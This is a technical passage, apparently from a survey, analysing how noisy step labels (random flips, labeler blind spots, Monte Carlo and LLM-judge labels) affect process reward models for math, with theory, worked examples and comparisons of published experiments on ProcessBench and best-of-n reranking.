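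This is consistent with the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues because the two results make different assumptions about the noise. The correction requires a noise rate that is the same for all steps with the same true label. Zhu and colleagues allow noise of any form, so the correction cannot be applied. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, similarly found a lower bound on the error proportional to the average noise rate, which a learner can beat only with some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Their upper bound is weak because, for the plain error rate, it allows a gap of up to three times the noise bound and so guarantees nothing once the noise bound reaches a third.

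An adversary can do more damage than random label flips with fewer wrong labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the classical theory, proves a limit for an adversary who controls a random share of the examples and can replace both their content and their labels. A learner that must keep its error below ε can't tolerate adversarial control over a share of ε/(1 + ε) or more, which is 4.8% for an error of 5%. It can tolerate random flips at any rate below 50%. Ordinary labelers aren't adversaries, but a labeler with a blind spot is closer to this adversary than to someone who occasionally clicks the wrong button.

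### Noise that scrambles the order

Uneven noise can also change the ranking of steps. A plainly wrong step of a type that labelers miss 60% of the time scores 0.6. A doubtful step with q = 0.5, of a type where labelers miss only 10% of errors and raise no false alarms, scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The plainly wrong step ranks higher, even though a + b is below 1 everywhere.

Menon and colleagues found conditions under which wrong labels do not change the order. Roughly, labels must become more reliable as the answer gets clearer, and the two error rates must also meet a condition on how they differ. This seems a fair description of careful people who find some steps harder to judge than others. Menon and colleagues simulated such errors on images of handwritten digits by flipping labels more often for digits that were easier to confuse. A simple linear method still told 0 from 9 with 98.5%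 accuracy when 12% of the training labels were wrong, and with 90% accuracy when 27% were.

Monte Carlo labels don't fit this description, because their errors depend heavily on how hard the problem is for the completer. The two invented completers in the earlier table can represent the same completer on two different problems. On a hard problem it marks many correct steps as wrong, and on an easy one it misses most errors.

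| Problem | Learned score of a correct step | Learned score of a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Hard for the completer | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Easy for the completer | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Within each problem, correct steps score higher than wrong ones, but a wrong step on the easy problem scores higher than a correct step on the hard one, so no single cutoff works for both. This is bad for error localization, which applies one cutoff to every problem. It matters less for best-of-n reranking, which only compares solutions to the same problem. The noise also varies within a problem. Less work remains after later steps, so false alarms probably become rarer toward the end of a solution.

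In the limit, a PRM trained on soft labels learns p, the probability that the completer succeeds from a step, while one trained on hard labels learns 1 − (1 − p)^K, where K is the number of continuations per step. The second expression always rises with p, so both PRMs rank steps in the same order, provided they can tell apart steps with different values of p. But a hard-label score of 0.5 corresponds to a success rate of only 8.3% with eight continuations and 4.2% with sixteen. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, the hard-label PRM therefore flags only steps from which the completer almost never succeeds, while the soft-label PRM flags all steps from which the completer fails more often than not.

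### Limited data

Random noise does its damage when data run short. Suppose labels flip with probability h whatever the true label, so that a = b = h. If a classifier is wrong on a share R of steps, it disagrees with the noisy labels on a share

$$h + (1-2h)\,R$$

because it disagrees with a true label when it is wrong and with a flipped one when it is right. With h = 0.2, a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the labels, and one that errs on 5% of steps disagrees with 23%. The better one still looks better, but the gap has shrunk from five points to three. Detecting a gap takes a number of samples in proportion to the inverse of its square, so the learner needs (5/3)² or about 2.8 times as many labels.

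Diochnos gives the full theorem, which goes back to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988. A learner that picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements out of a finite set H will have an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels m satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2h)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

The proof uses a standard bound to show that, with this many labels, every classifier's measured disagreement rate is probably within half the shrunken gap of its true value. Noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2h)², which is 1.6 for h = 0.1, 6 for h = 0.3 and 25 for h = 0.4. If the 33.5% to 39% disagreement between Monte Carlo and human labels consisted entirely of random flips, the factor would be roughly 9 to 21.

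A developer could use the extra labels on new steps, or label the same steps repeatedly and take a majority vote. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares these two plans as baselines and finds that they need about the same total number of labels, with voting requiring slightly more. Neither plan helps with steps that the labeler always gets wrong, since asking the same labeler eight times gives the same wrong label each time.

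*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* examines the cost of noise during training itself, in a simplified model where the PRM is a logistic regression on fixed features. Each labeled step changes the weights by an amount that depends on its gradient, which is the score minus the label, times the step's feature vector. At the best weights for clean labels, the average squared gradient is q(1 − q) times the squared length of that vector. With flip rate h, the factor becomes

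$$(1-4h)\,q(1-q) + h$$

When one label in ten is flipped (h = 0.1), the factor for a toss-up step with q = 0.5 stays at 0.25, because its label was already completely unpredictable. For an easy step with q = 0.99, the factor rises from 0.0099 to 0.106, almost eleven times as large. An easy step should barely move the model, but this one's factor is now more than 40% of the toss-up step's, and most steps in a typical solution are probably easy.

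Part of that push is systematic. At q = 0.99, the average gradient under noise is h(2q − 1) = 0.098, which pulls the score down toward 0.892, as the formula for s predicts. The square of that average is only about 9% of the 0.106. The rest is random variation, which averages out over many steps but slows training until it does. The paper concludes that noisy gradients limit training more than a shortage of examples does, which fits its finding that discarding most of the data at random does little harm.

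The same paper estimates how far to trust a Monte Carlo label from the number of successful continuations. Suppose a developer wants steps from which the completer succeeds at least a quarter of the time, and all success rates are equally likely beforehand. If one of sixteen continuations succeeds, the step has a 95% chance of falling short, but its hard label is still "correct". If eight succeed, the chance is about 1%. These probabilities describe how well the completer does from the step, not whether the step is correct.

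### Consequences for error localization

Suppose random noise labels a fraction a of wrong steps as correct and a fraction b of correct steps as wrong. With unlimited data, this noise doesn't harm error localization as long as a and b are both below 0.5, because clearly wrong steps score a, clearly correct ones score 1 − b, and the usual cutoff of 0.5 separates them. In practice, scores scatter around these values, and noise narrows the gap between them. With a = 0.3, a wrong step is only 0.2 below the cutoff instead of 0.5, so a smaller estimation error can push its score above the cutoff.

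If labelers wrongly reject a random 5% of correct steps, then in the limit the PRM scores every correct step 0.95 and passes it. If they instead always reject one kind of correct step, perhaps those that skip some algebra, the PRM learns to reject that kind too. When such steps make up 5% of correct steps and turn up independently throughout the solutions, the PRM passes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of flawless ten-step solutions.

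A PRM that has learned systematic false alarms also places some errors too early. If a flawed solution has its first mistake at step 4, the PRM must first accept three correct steps, which happens 86% of the time. With accuracies of 86% on flawed solutions and 60% on flawless ones, its F1 score is about 70. The PRM with the blind spot for one error type in five has accuracies of 80% and 100%, so its F1 is about 89. Yet if 73% of steps are correct, the systematic false alarms make up only 3.7% of all labels, against 5.4% for the blind spot. A small systematic error on correct steps can lower F1 more than a larger one on wrong steps because a single false alarm before the first mistake makes the PRM's answer wrong for the whole solution.

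How the error is located also matters. Instead of applying a cutoff, one can choose the most probable position for the first error, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* does for its baseline, a prompted language model. The probability that the first error is at step j is the product of the scores before step j, times one minus the score at step j. Suppose b = 0.1 and every step of a solution is correct, so that every score is 0.9. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is then 0.1, and the probability of no error is 0.9^n for a solution of n steps. From 22 steps on, 0.9^n is below 0.1, so this method puts an error at step 1 of a correct solution. A cutoff of 0.5 would pass the same solution at any length.

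### Consequences for best-of-n reranking

For best-of-n, the effect of random noise depends on the rule that combines step scores. Taking the minimum or the last step's score ranks solutions as it would with clean labels, because the learned score rises with q. The mean also keeps its clean-label ranking, even when several good steps outweigh a bad one, because the average of a + (1 − a − b)q over the steps is a + (1 − a − b) times the average q.

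Multiplying the step scores does change the order of solutions. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a three-step solution that is wrong at the last step scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243, while a flawless fourteen-step solution scores 0.9¹⁴ = 0.229. With clean labels, the first would score 0 and the second 1. Correct steps mislabeled as wrong in the training data lower the score of each correct step from 1 to 0.9, and multiplying compounds the reduction, so long solutions score low even when every step is correct.

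Anyone who knows a and b can undo this by converting each score s back to q = (s − a)/(1 − a − b) before multiplying. Otherwise, taking the minimum is safer when labels are noisy and solutions differ in length. Lightman and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy from the two rules, which suggests that false alarms were fairly rare in PRM800K or that the solutions to each problem were of similar length.

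All of these rules fail when labelers have a blind spot, a kind of mistake they always miss. Suppose a generator produces eight solutions to a problem, of which two are flawless, three contain only the blind-spot mistake, and three contain other mistakes. Under the minimum rule, a PRM trained on random misses picks a flawless solution every time. With the blind spot, five solutions tie for first place, and the PRM picks a flawless one only 40% of the time. The damage depends on how often the generator makes the mistake, even if it was rare in the training data. A generator and a labeling model trained on similar text might well share a weakness, in which case the damage would be greater than one would expect from the missed-error rate.

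### What the derivations take for granted

All of the limiting results assume a model flexible enough to learn s for every kind of step. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio for a case where this assumption fails. With a linear model and a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, random flips alone can produce a classifier that does no better than guessing. A PRM with frozen features and one small scoring layer could in principle have this problem. Most developers also train the underlying language model, which makes the assumption more plausible, though nobody has proved it for such networks.

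These theoretical results also assume that label mistakes on different steps are independent. But marking the first error in a solution too late mislabels several steps at once, so a dataset contains fewer independent mistakes than its noise rate implies, and random noise takes more data to average out.

Finally, the theory assumes that training reaches the limit of unlimited data and the lowest possible loss. On a fixed dataset, a large network trained for long enough can memorize wrong labels and score those steps at 0 or 1 instead of at s. Most PRMs get only one or a few passes over the data, and they start from a language model that already knows some mathematics. Such a model may score the false cosine identity low before it has seen any labels, or learn to score it low from similar errors that the labelers did catch. With random noise, real PRMs should therefore do somewhat worse than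 the limit, which is the best case. When labelers have a blind spot, the limit is closer to the worst case, because a PRM that stops well short of it may catch some of the errors that its labelers never did.

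## Experiments that add wrong labels on purpose

In theory, a PRM can tolerate a lot of random noise. The direct way to test this is to take mostly correct labels, corrupt a known share of them, and train the same model on each version. Hardly anyone has done this with PRMs. The only clear case appears to be an appendix by Jia and colleagues, which covers one kind of label error in mathematics and uses labels for whole solutions instead of steps.

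Most other work starts from labels that are already noisy. Xie and colleagues and Ding and colleagues train on Monte Carlo labels and try to repair them, so they can only estimate the noise rate. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* compares subsets of Monte Carlo labels without flipping any. Nobody seems to have run flip experiments on PRMs that score code, agents' actions or reasoning about images, or to have measured best-of-n reranking after corrupting any PRM's training labels. Injected noise is more common in reinforcement learning, where *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupts unit test results and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) corrupts reference answers.

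### Flawed solutions labeled correct

Jia and colleagues began with about 37,500 training solutions from PRM800K. They labeled a solution flawed if the human labelers had found an error anywhere in it, dropped the step labels, and balanced the set to 30,000 solutions, half of them flawed. They then replaced 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the 15,000 flawless solutions with flawed ones but kept the label "correct", so every wrong label is a missed error.

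Deliberately labeling flawed solutions as correct imitates a mistake that happens naturally. Anyone who labels solutions by their final answer will accept those that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

The percentages that Jia and colleagues report are shares of the flawless half, so they look larger than the noise rate of the whole dataset. Converted, they are:

| Flawless solutions replaced | Wrong labels | Share of all labels | Share of flawed solutions labeled correct |
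|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 750 | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 15% | 2,250 | 7.5% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 3,000 | 10.0% | 16.7% |

The left-hand column is the share of solutions labeled correct that contain an error. In ProcessBench, this share is 3.5% for GSM8K problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH problems when solutions are labeled by their final answers. The experiment therefore covers the rate expected on grade-school problems but stops far short of the rate on the hardest ones. At 51.8%, about 34% of the flawed solutions in the balanced set would be labeled correct, twice the highest rate that Jia and colleagues tried.

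The paper doesn't say where the replacement solutions came from. They most likely came from the 7,500 or so PRM800K solutions left over after balancing. If so, most of them probably end in a wrong answer, because PRM800K's labelers were mostly shown convincing solutions with wrong answers. The labeling mistake that occurs naturally involves flawed solutions that end in a right answer, and a model may find those flaws harder to recognize.

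### How one label per solution becomes a score per step

A PRM trained on solution labels needs a rule that connects its step scores to the label. Jia and colleagues take theirs from multiple instance learning, a set of methods for classifying single items when only groups of items have labels. A typical use is locating a tumor on a microscope slide when only the whole slide is labeled. In their method, each group is a solution, and the items are its prefixes.

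The model gives each prefix an error probability p_t, which is high when it thinks the solution has already gone wrong. The solution's overall score P is a weighted average of these probabilities:

$$P = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,\exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\sum_t \exp(p_t/\alpha)}$$

P is a weighted average of the prefixes' error probabilities p_t. The weights are proportional to exp(p_t/α), so prefixes with higher error probabilities count more. As the temperature α approaches zero, P approaches the largest p_t, and as α grows, P approaches the plain mean. The training loss is the cross-entropy between P and the solution's label.

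Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at step 3, and the model gives its prefixes error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. With α = 0.2, the first two prefixes get weights of 0.006 each and the last three get 0.33 each, so P is 0.89, compared with a plain mean of 0.58. If the label is "flawed", the loss is 0.12. If the label is "correct" by mistake, the loss is 2.21, and training pushes down the error probabilities of the last three prefixes, which contain the error, about 55 times as hard as those of the first two.

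Taking the maximum error probability over the prefixes would match the labels more closely than a weighted average, since a solution is flawed exactly when at least one of its prefixes is. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the PRM quickly turned into an ORM. Its error probabilities stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped, because the last prefix contains the whole solution and is enough to predict the label. The weighted average avoids this by giving every prefix some influence.

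Jia and colleagues also treat the weights as constants when they compute each training update, which matters particularly for wrong labels. If the weights in the example could change too, training could lower P by raising the error probabilities of steps 1 and 2, which would shift weight away from the high scores. Training on a missed error would then make correct steps look wrong. Even on clean labels, holding the weights constant raised the average ProcessBench F1 from 62.46 to 64.31.

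Jia and colleagues prove that for small enough α the expected loss is lowest when every prefix gets its true label, under the mild condition that no group of correct prefixes appears almost exclusively in flawed solutions. The proof also assumes that the solution labels are correct, which is no longer true once errors are injected.

The method performs nearly as well without step labels. On the clean balanced set, its average F1 was close to that of a PRM trained on the original step labels. On a dataset covering 14 subjects, including law and chemistry, its F1 was 46.0, compared with 49.5 when training used step labels.

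### What the missed errors did to localization

The model in the noise experiment was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, with α = 0.2. Apart from the replaced solutions, training was the same at every noise level. These are the F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Problem set | None replaced | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 15% replaced | 20% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.08 | 72.77 | 76.42 | 74.61 | 73.81 |
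| MATH | 69.22 | 69.82 | 68.13 | 69.22 | 68.09 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.19 | 54.35 | 54.80 | 55.38 | 53.55 |
| Omni-MATH | 52.76 | 52.76 | 50.33 | 52.02 | 52.35 |
| Average | 64.31 | 62.43 | 62.42 | 62.81 | 61.95 |

At the highest noise level, the average is 2.36 points lower than with clean labels. Jia and colleagues report that the method keeps 96.3% of its clean-label performance and call it robust to this kind of noise.

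The decline is oddly uneven, though. Most of it, 1.88 points, comes with the first 5% of labels replaced, and after that the average hardly moves. The PRM with 15% replaced did better than those with 5% and 10%. On GSM8K problems, the score fell by more than five points at 5% and then recovered by more than three and a half at 10%, and adding more wrong labels can't explain that recovery.

Jia and colleagues don't mention repeated runs or different random seeds for this experiment, so we can't tell how much two PRMs trained on the same clean data would differ. Some of the unevenness surely comes from the size of the test. The GSM8K portion has only 400 solutions, so an accuracy of 75% has a sampling error of about two points. Testing all five PRMs on the same solutions cancels some of this error when comparing them, but it doesn't remove the randomness of training.

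The clean run in the table may have scored a little high, which would make the noise look more harmful than it is. Jia and colleagues compared several temperatures on clean labels, and α = 0.2 gave the best average F1 on ProcessBench, the same benchmark the noise experiment uses. The clean score is therefore the best of several, while the noisy runs used the same α without any search of their own. The other possible reading is that even a few missed errors lower the score by about two points and more of them lower it almost no further, which would be strange.

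Either way, the damage is small, which agrees with the theory. At the highest noise level, 16.7% of flawed solutions carry the wrong label. If this carried over directly to steps, a plainly wrong step would score about 0.17 for correctness instead of 0, still far below the usual cutoff of 0.5. The PRM would flag a step only if it was more than 60% likely to be wrong, instead of 50%, so its verdict would change only on doubtful steps. If so, accuracy should have fallen on flawed solutions and held steady or risen on flawless ones. Jia and colleagues report only the F1 scores at each noise level, which aren't enough to check this.

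The training was also short. One pass over 30,000 solutions in batches of 512 is about 59 updates, and each wrong label appears only once, so the model had little chance to memorize them. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, saw PRMs overfit quickly on uncorrected Monte Carlo labels.

Jia and colleagues report no best-of-n results for the noisy PRMs. They ran best-of-n tests elsewhere in the same work, with 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained on final-answer labels, and could presumably have done the same here.

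### Why step labels could behave differently

Carrying the result over to PRMs trained with step-by-step cross-entropy is risky for several reasons.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that it doesn't test the effect of marking an error too late, because solution labels can't record where an error occurs. If Monte Carlo labeling puts the first error two steps late, two wrong steps are labeled correct, but the solution still counts as flawed. Its solution label is therefore right, and the pooled loss is unaffected.

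A single labeling mistake can also have more effect in step-by-step training. Suppose someone labels a ten-step solution entirely correct when its first error is at step 3. In the pooled loss, this is one wrong label out of 30,000. With step labels, it is eight wrong labels, from step 3 to step 10, all wrong in the same direction. Mislabeled long solutions would therefore do more damage than short ones, though long solutions would also contribute more good labels when labeled correctly.

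On the other hand, step labels carry information that solution labels lack. From a solution correctly labeled as going wrong at step 3, the PRM learns that steps 1 and 2 are fine, whereas a PRM trained with the pooled loss has to infer this by comparing many solutions. That extra information might make step-by-step training more resistant to missed errors. It's an open question which effect is larger. Jia and colleagues had a step-supervised PRM trained on the same 30,000 solutions, and training it on the same replaced solutions would have been the most useful addition to their experiment.

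Nobody seems to have tested false alarms either. They might well lower F1 more than missed errors at the same rate, since one wrongly flagged step can make the verdict on a whole solution wrong. With solution labels, a false alarm would be a flawless solution labeled flawed, and the pooled loss would then raise the error probability of whichever step already looked most likely to be wrong.

### Random choices in place of the PRM's ranking

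*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes its noise study as measuring sensitivity to PRM "label noise". But the study adds noise when the system chooses between candidates, and leaves the training labels and the PRM's scores unchanged.

Shen and colleagues' system builds a solution step by step. At each step, a 7-billion-parameter language model proposes five candidates, the PRM scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. To add noise, they had the system pick a candidate at random with probability p instead. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using both a plain PRM and a "value" version that also learns from whether sampled continuations reach the right answer. They repeated the test for engagement, the share of solutions that a language model judge found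 engaging to read.

| Chance of a random pick | Accuracy, PRM | Accuracy, value version | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.799 | 0.719 |
| 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.794 | 0.692 |
| 0.25 | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.659 |
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.598 |
| No scorer at all | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.513 |

Shen and colleagues stress that accuracy with the PRM keeps 94.9% of its clean value even at p = 0.5. This sounds more impressive than it is. The language model alone gets 68.5% of the problems right, which is already 89.8% of the clean value. The fairer measure is how much of the PRM's contribution survives, and at p = 0.5 that is about half:

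| Chance of a random pick | Gain kept, PRM | Gain kept, value version | Gain kept, engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 95% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 66% | 74% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 57% | 41% |

The gain shrinks roughly in line with the share of choices left to the PRM, as one would expect if each good choice helps a little on its own. With the default way of splitting them, solutions took about seven steps, so at p = 0.5 more than 99% of solutions would have included at least one random pick. If a single random pick were enough to ruin a solution, almost none of the gain would have survived.

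It also helps that a random pick is a normal step from a model that usually solves these problems. One random pick in five lands on the top-scoring candidate anyway, so the system still chose that candidate about 60% of the time at p = 0.5. Shen and colleagues compare this noise level to "coin-flip reliability", but a scorer with no information would correspond to p = 1.

The results in the table are averages over three runs, and the clean accuracies vary between runs by 0.5 to 1.7 points, so small differences may not be reliable. The value version's loss of half a point at p = 0.1 could easily be chance.

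The experiment shows that the step-by-step method degrades gradually when selection is unreliable, which is useful to know for a system whose PRM is mediocre. It doesn't show what wrong training labels do to best-of-n, because random picks don't reproduce the effect of either random label flips or a blind spot. Random label flips leave the ranking intact given enough data. A blind spot would make the PRM prefer the same kind of flawed step every time, which could be worse than choosing at random.

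### Older evidence from control tasks and images

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) describes an experiment closer to the pooled-label one, done before PRMs for language models were common. Its reward models were for simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft. As with Jia and colleagues, each label covered a whole sequence of actions, and the model had to infer what each step contributed. To add noise, the researchers swapped labels between sequences, varying the share swapped from zero to half. A swap makes one label too high and the other too low, so it produces errors in both directions, unlike the replaced solutions in PRM800K.

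Performance fell as the noise grew, faster on some tasks than on others. The best model, which had a memory of earlier steps, usually stayed ahead of the others. On all but one measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before it did as badly as a simpler baseline trained on clean labels. The experiment used three repeats, more than the PRM experiment seems to have had. But the networks were small and predicted numerical rewards, so the 30% figure shouldn't be read as a threshold for PRMs.

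The best-known result of this kind is from image classification. In *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. The networks still got more than 90% of the test digits right.

The even spread of the random labels explains most of this. With ten digits, 100 random labels add about ten to each digit, and the one correct label brings the right digit to about 11. The right digit is still the most common label, so a network with enough examples can learn it. More noise requires more data, and handwritten digits are an easy problem with tens of thousands of training images.

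Step labels have only two values, so adding 100 random labels to each correct one would make 49.5% of the labels wrong. By the sample-size formula for random flips, training would then need about 10,000 times as many labels, which is more than anyone has. The digits result also depends on the wrong labels being spread evenly, and it would fail for 4s if a labeler marked most of them as 9s.

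## The same model trained on cleaner and noisier labels

Many developers have to choose between label sources of different quality. Several teams have trained the same model on labels from people, from a prompted language model and from Monte Carlo labeling. The naturally occurring noise in these comparisons has much larger effects than the injected errors. The results are also harder to interpret, because changing the source of the labels usually changes the problems, the solutions and the amount of data too.

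### Four sets of labels for one model

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, made the fullest comparison. They started every PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned for mathematics, and trained it on one of four datasets. Two contain the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model acting as judge. The third is Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues labeled by Monte Carlo, and the fourth is PRM800K, which has human labels.

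| Source of labels | Samples | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's solutions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The best-of-8 figures are averages over seven benchmarks, on which a majority vote gets 66.2%. None of the four PRMs beats it.

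In the last three rows, the two tests rank the PRMs in exactly opposite order, with human labels best for locating errors and worst for choosing answers. But the scores span 27.6 points on ProcessBench and only 1.6 on best-of-8, where Minerva Math alone accounts for two-thirds of the one-point lead of Monte Carlo labels over human labels. The Math-Shepherd PRM doesn't fit the pattern, since it comes last on both tests. So it's safer to conclude that best-of-8 barely distinguishes these PRMs than that noisy labels make a PRM better at reranking.

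The PRM trained on human labels did best on ProcessBench, although those labels cover only problems from the MATH dataset. On the harder OlympiadBench problems, its F1 was 50.7, against 39.4 with the judge's labels and 19.4 with Monte Carlo labels on the same team's solutions. All four PRMs still had a higher average F1 than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scored 19.9 when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to find the errors without further training.

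*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, still reports that automatic step labels can be worse than those from language models and people. It refers to "comparative studies" but cites only one, apparently the one discussed here.

### Identical solutions, different labels

Only the two PRMs trained on the 860,000 solutions differ in nothing but their labels. These are the two accuracies behind their F1 scores:

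| Problem set | Errors found, Monte Carlo | Errors found, judge | Flawless passed, Monte Carlo | Flawless passed, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.3% | 44.0% | 91.2% | 99.0% |
| MATH | 35.2% | 33.5% | 71.9% | 94.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 12.7% | 24.7% | 41.3% | 97.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 12.1% | 22.3% | 54.4% | 95.4% |

On grade-school problems, the Monte Carlo labels are better, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9 for the judge's labels, but the judge's labels do better on harder problems. One likely reason is that completers mark correct steps as wrong more often on hard problems, and a PRM trained on their labels learns to do the same.

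The PRM passes only 41.3% of flawless OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. If it rejected each correct step independently with the same probability, that pass rate would mean rejecting about one correct step in ten. False alarms at this rate can't explain all of the errors it fails to locate. It would still get past three correct steps 74% of the time, and so reach most errors that occur at step 4. Since it finds only 12.7% of OlympiadBench errors, it must also be passing many wrong steps.

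The PRM trained on the judge's labels has the opposite weakness. It hardly ever rejects a flawless solution, but it misses most errors. The judge itself did better when Zheng and colleagues prompted the same 72-billion-parameter model to find errors in ProcessBench and took a majority vote over eight attempts. Its average F1 was 61.2, compared with the PRM's 46.5. On OlympiadBench, the judge found 38.7% of errors and the PRM found 24.7%.

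The student's size probably explains some of this gap, but the usual cutoff of 0.5 probably adds to it. On hard problems the judge catches fewer than half of the errors overall, so at that cutoff the student probably misses many types of error that the judge catches only sometimes.

### Keeping the solutions on which two labelers agree

Zhang and colleagues combined Monte Carlo labels with an LLM judge's labels through consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if both sets of labels mark the same step as the first error or both mark no error. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on them was far better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as the one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs hardly differed on best-of-8.

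In the cosine example, one lucky continuation gave the false identity in step 3 a "correct" Monte Carlo label, so Monte Carlo labeling puts the first error at step 4 or 5. If the judge puts it at step 3, the two disagree and the filter drops the solution. If the judge misses the false identity and finds no error at all, the filter still drops the solution, because the final answer is wrong and Monte Carlo labeling will almost certainly reject the last step.

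Consensus filtering should work best against mistakes that change the final answer. When a flawed solution happens to end with the correct answer, Monte Carlo labeling often finds no error in it. If the judge also misses the error, the solution stays in the dataset labeled as flawless.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the judge locates the first error correctly in 70% of solutions and Monte Carlo labeling in 50%, and that their mistakes are independent. Both are then right on 35% of solutions and both wrong on 15%. If they pick the same wrong location in a fifth of the solutions they both get wrong, the filter keeps 38% of all solutions, and 8% of those it keeps are labeled wrong. If they pick the same wrong location in half of them, that error rate rises to 18%. The benefit depends mostly on whether the two labelers make different mistakes. A judge that reads the step and a completer that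 never judges it are a good pair in this respect.

The filter keeps 40% of the data, which changes the mix of examples as well as their quality, and it probably favors easier problems. The comparison of three models does not include a PRM trained on a random 40% of the data, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from cleaner labels.

A larger run, in which the filter cut 3 million samples to 1.5 million, supports the idea that the filter removes noise. Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were much better afterward. Zhang and colleagues think the noise had been hiding the difference. The PRM they released, trained on the filtered samples with hard labels, has an average F1 of 73.5. That is 12 points above the judge's score, although the judge has ten times as many parameters. If many of the remaining label errors are random, a PRM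 can average them out and become better than its labelers, as the theory allows.

The filtered PRM also chose answers better than majority vote, scoring 67.6% on best-of-8. Developers now use similar filters on other kinds of labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* takes its final-answer labels from a dataset filtered by a language model judge, to include fewer solutions that reach a correct answer through bad reasoning.

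### Where the noisier model loses its score

Ding and colleagues compare the two PRMs at the extremes of the first table, Math-Shepherd and PRM800K. They took the ProcessBench scores, 28.9 and 56.5, from earlier work, so these scores don't independently replicate the gap. But they reran best-of-8 for both PRMs on the same candidate answers from four benchmarks, ranking solutions by the lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores.

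The table gives the accuracies behind the two F1 scores:

| Problem set | Errors found, Math-Shepherd | Errors found, PRM800K | Flawless passed, Math-Shepherd | Flawless passed, PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.4% | 53.1% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| MATH | 18.9% | 48.0% | 96.6% | 90.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 7.4% | 35.7% | 93.8% | 87.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 4.0% | 29.8% | 95.0% | 86.3% |

The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels is slightly better than the one trained on human labels at passing flawless solutions, so its whole deficit comes from flawed ones. Of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, it locates the error in about 30, while the PRM trained on human labels locates it in about 226. These accuracies don't show whether a PRM failed on a flawed solution by finding no error or by flagging the wrong step. But the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels flags a step in only one flawless solution in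 twenty, so it probably fails on most flawed solutions by finding no error.

Monte Carlo labels led to opposite errors in the PRMs trained on the two datasets. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd accepts nearly everything on hard problems, while the one trained on the Qwen team's solutions rejects about half of the flawless solutions. The mix of problems is a likely reason. Math-Shepherd contains only GSM8K and MATH problems, while the Qwen team drew on about 500,000 problems, which may include many that their completers could rarely solve.

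Part of the 28.9 could also come from the cutoff, because training labels that miss errors push up the scores of wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues tuned the cutoff on the GSM8K problems for one family of public PRMs, but used the other PRMs' predictions unchanged. A higher cutoff might catch some of the missed errors, but it would also raise more false alarms.

### Why reranking hides the damage

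The same two PRMs differ by 28 points in F1 but by only one point in best-of-8 accuracy, where they score 68.3% and 69.3%. Majority vote scores 68.7%, a perfect chooser would score 75.7%, and the generator's single most likely answer is right 66.7% of the time.

On most problems, the PRM's choice doesn't affect the result, because the eight candidates are either all right or all wrong. In this test, 24.3% of problems have no correct candidate. If all eight were correct on another 60%, a figure made up for illustration, the PRM's choice would matter on only the remaining 15.7%, where the two PRMs would pick a correct answer 53% and 59% of the time. Their results differ little on GSM8K, where both get about 97%, and most on OlympiadBench, where they get 42.3% and 45.0%.

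Reranking tests also check only the final answer, so a PRM is not penalized for giving high scores to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench. On the 259 from Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd located 1.2% of the errors, the one trained on PRM800K 28.2%, and the one trained on filtered labels 56.0%.

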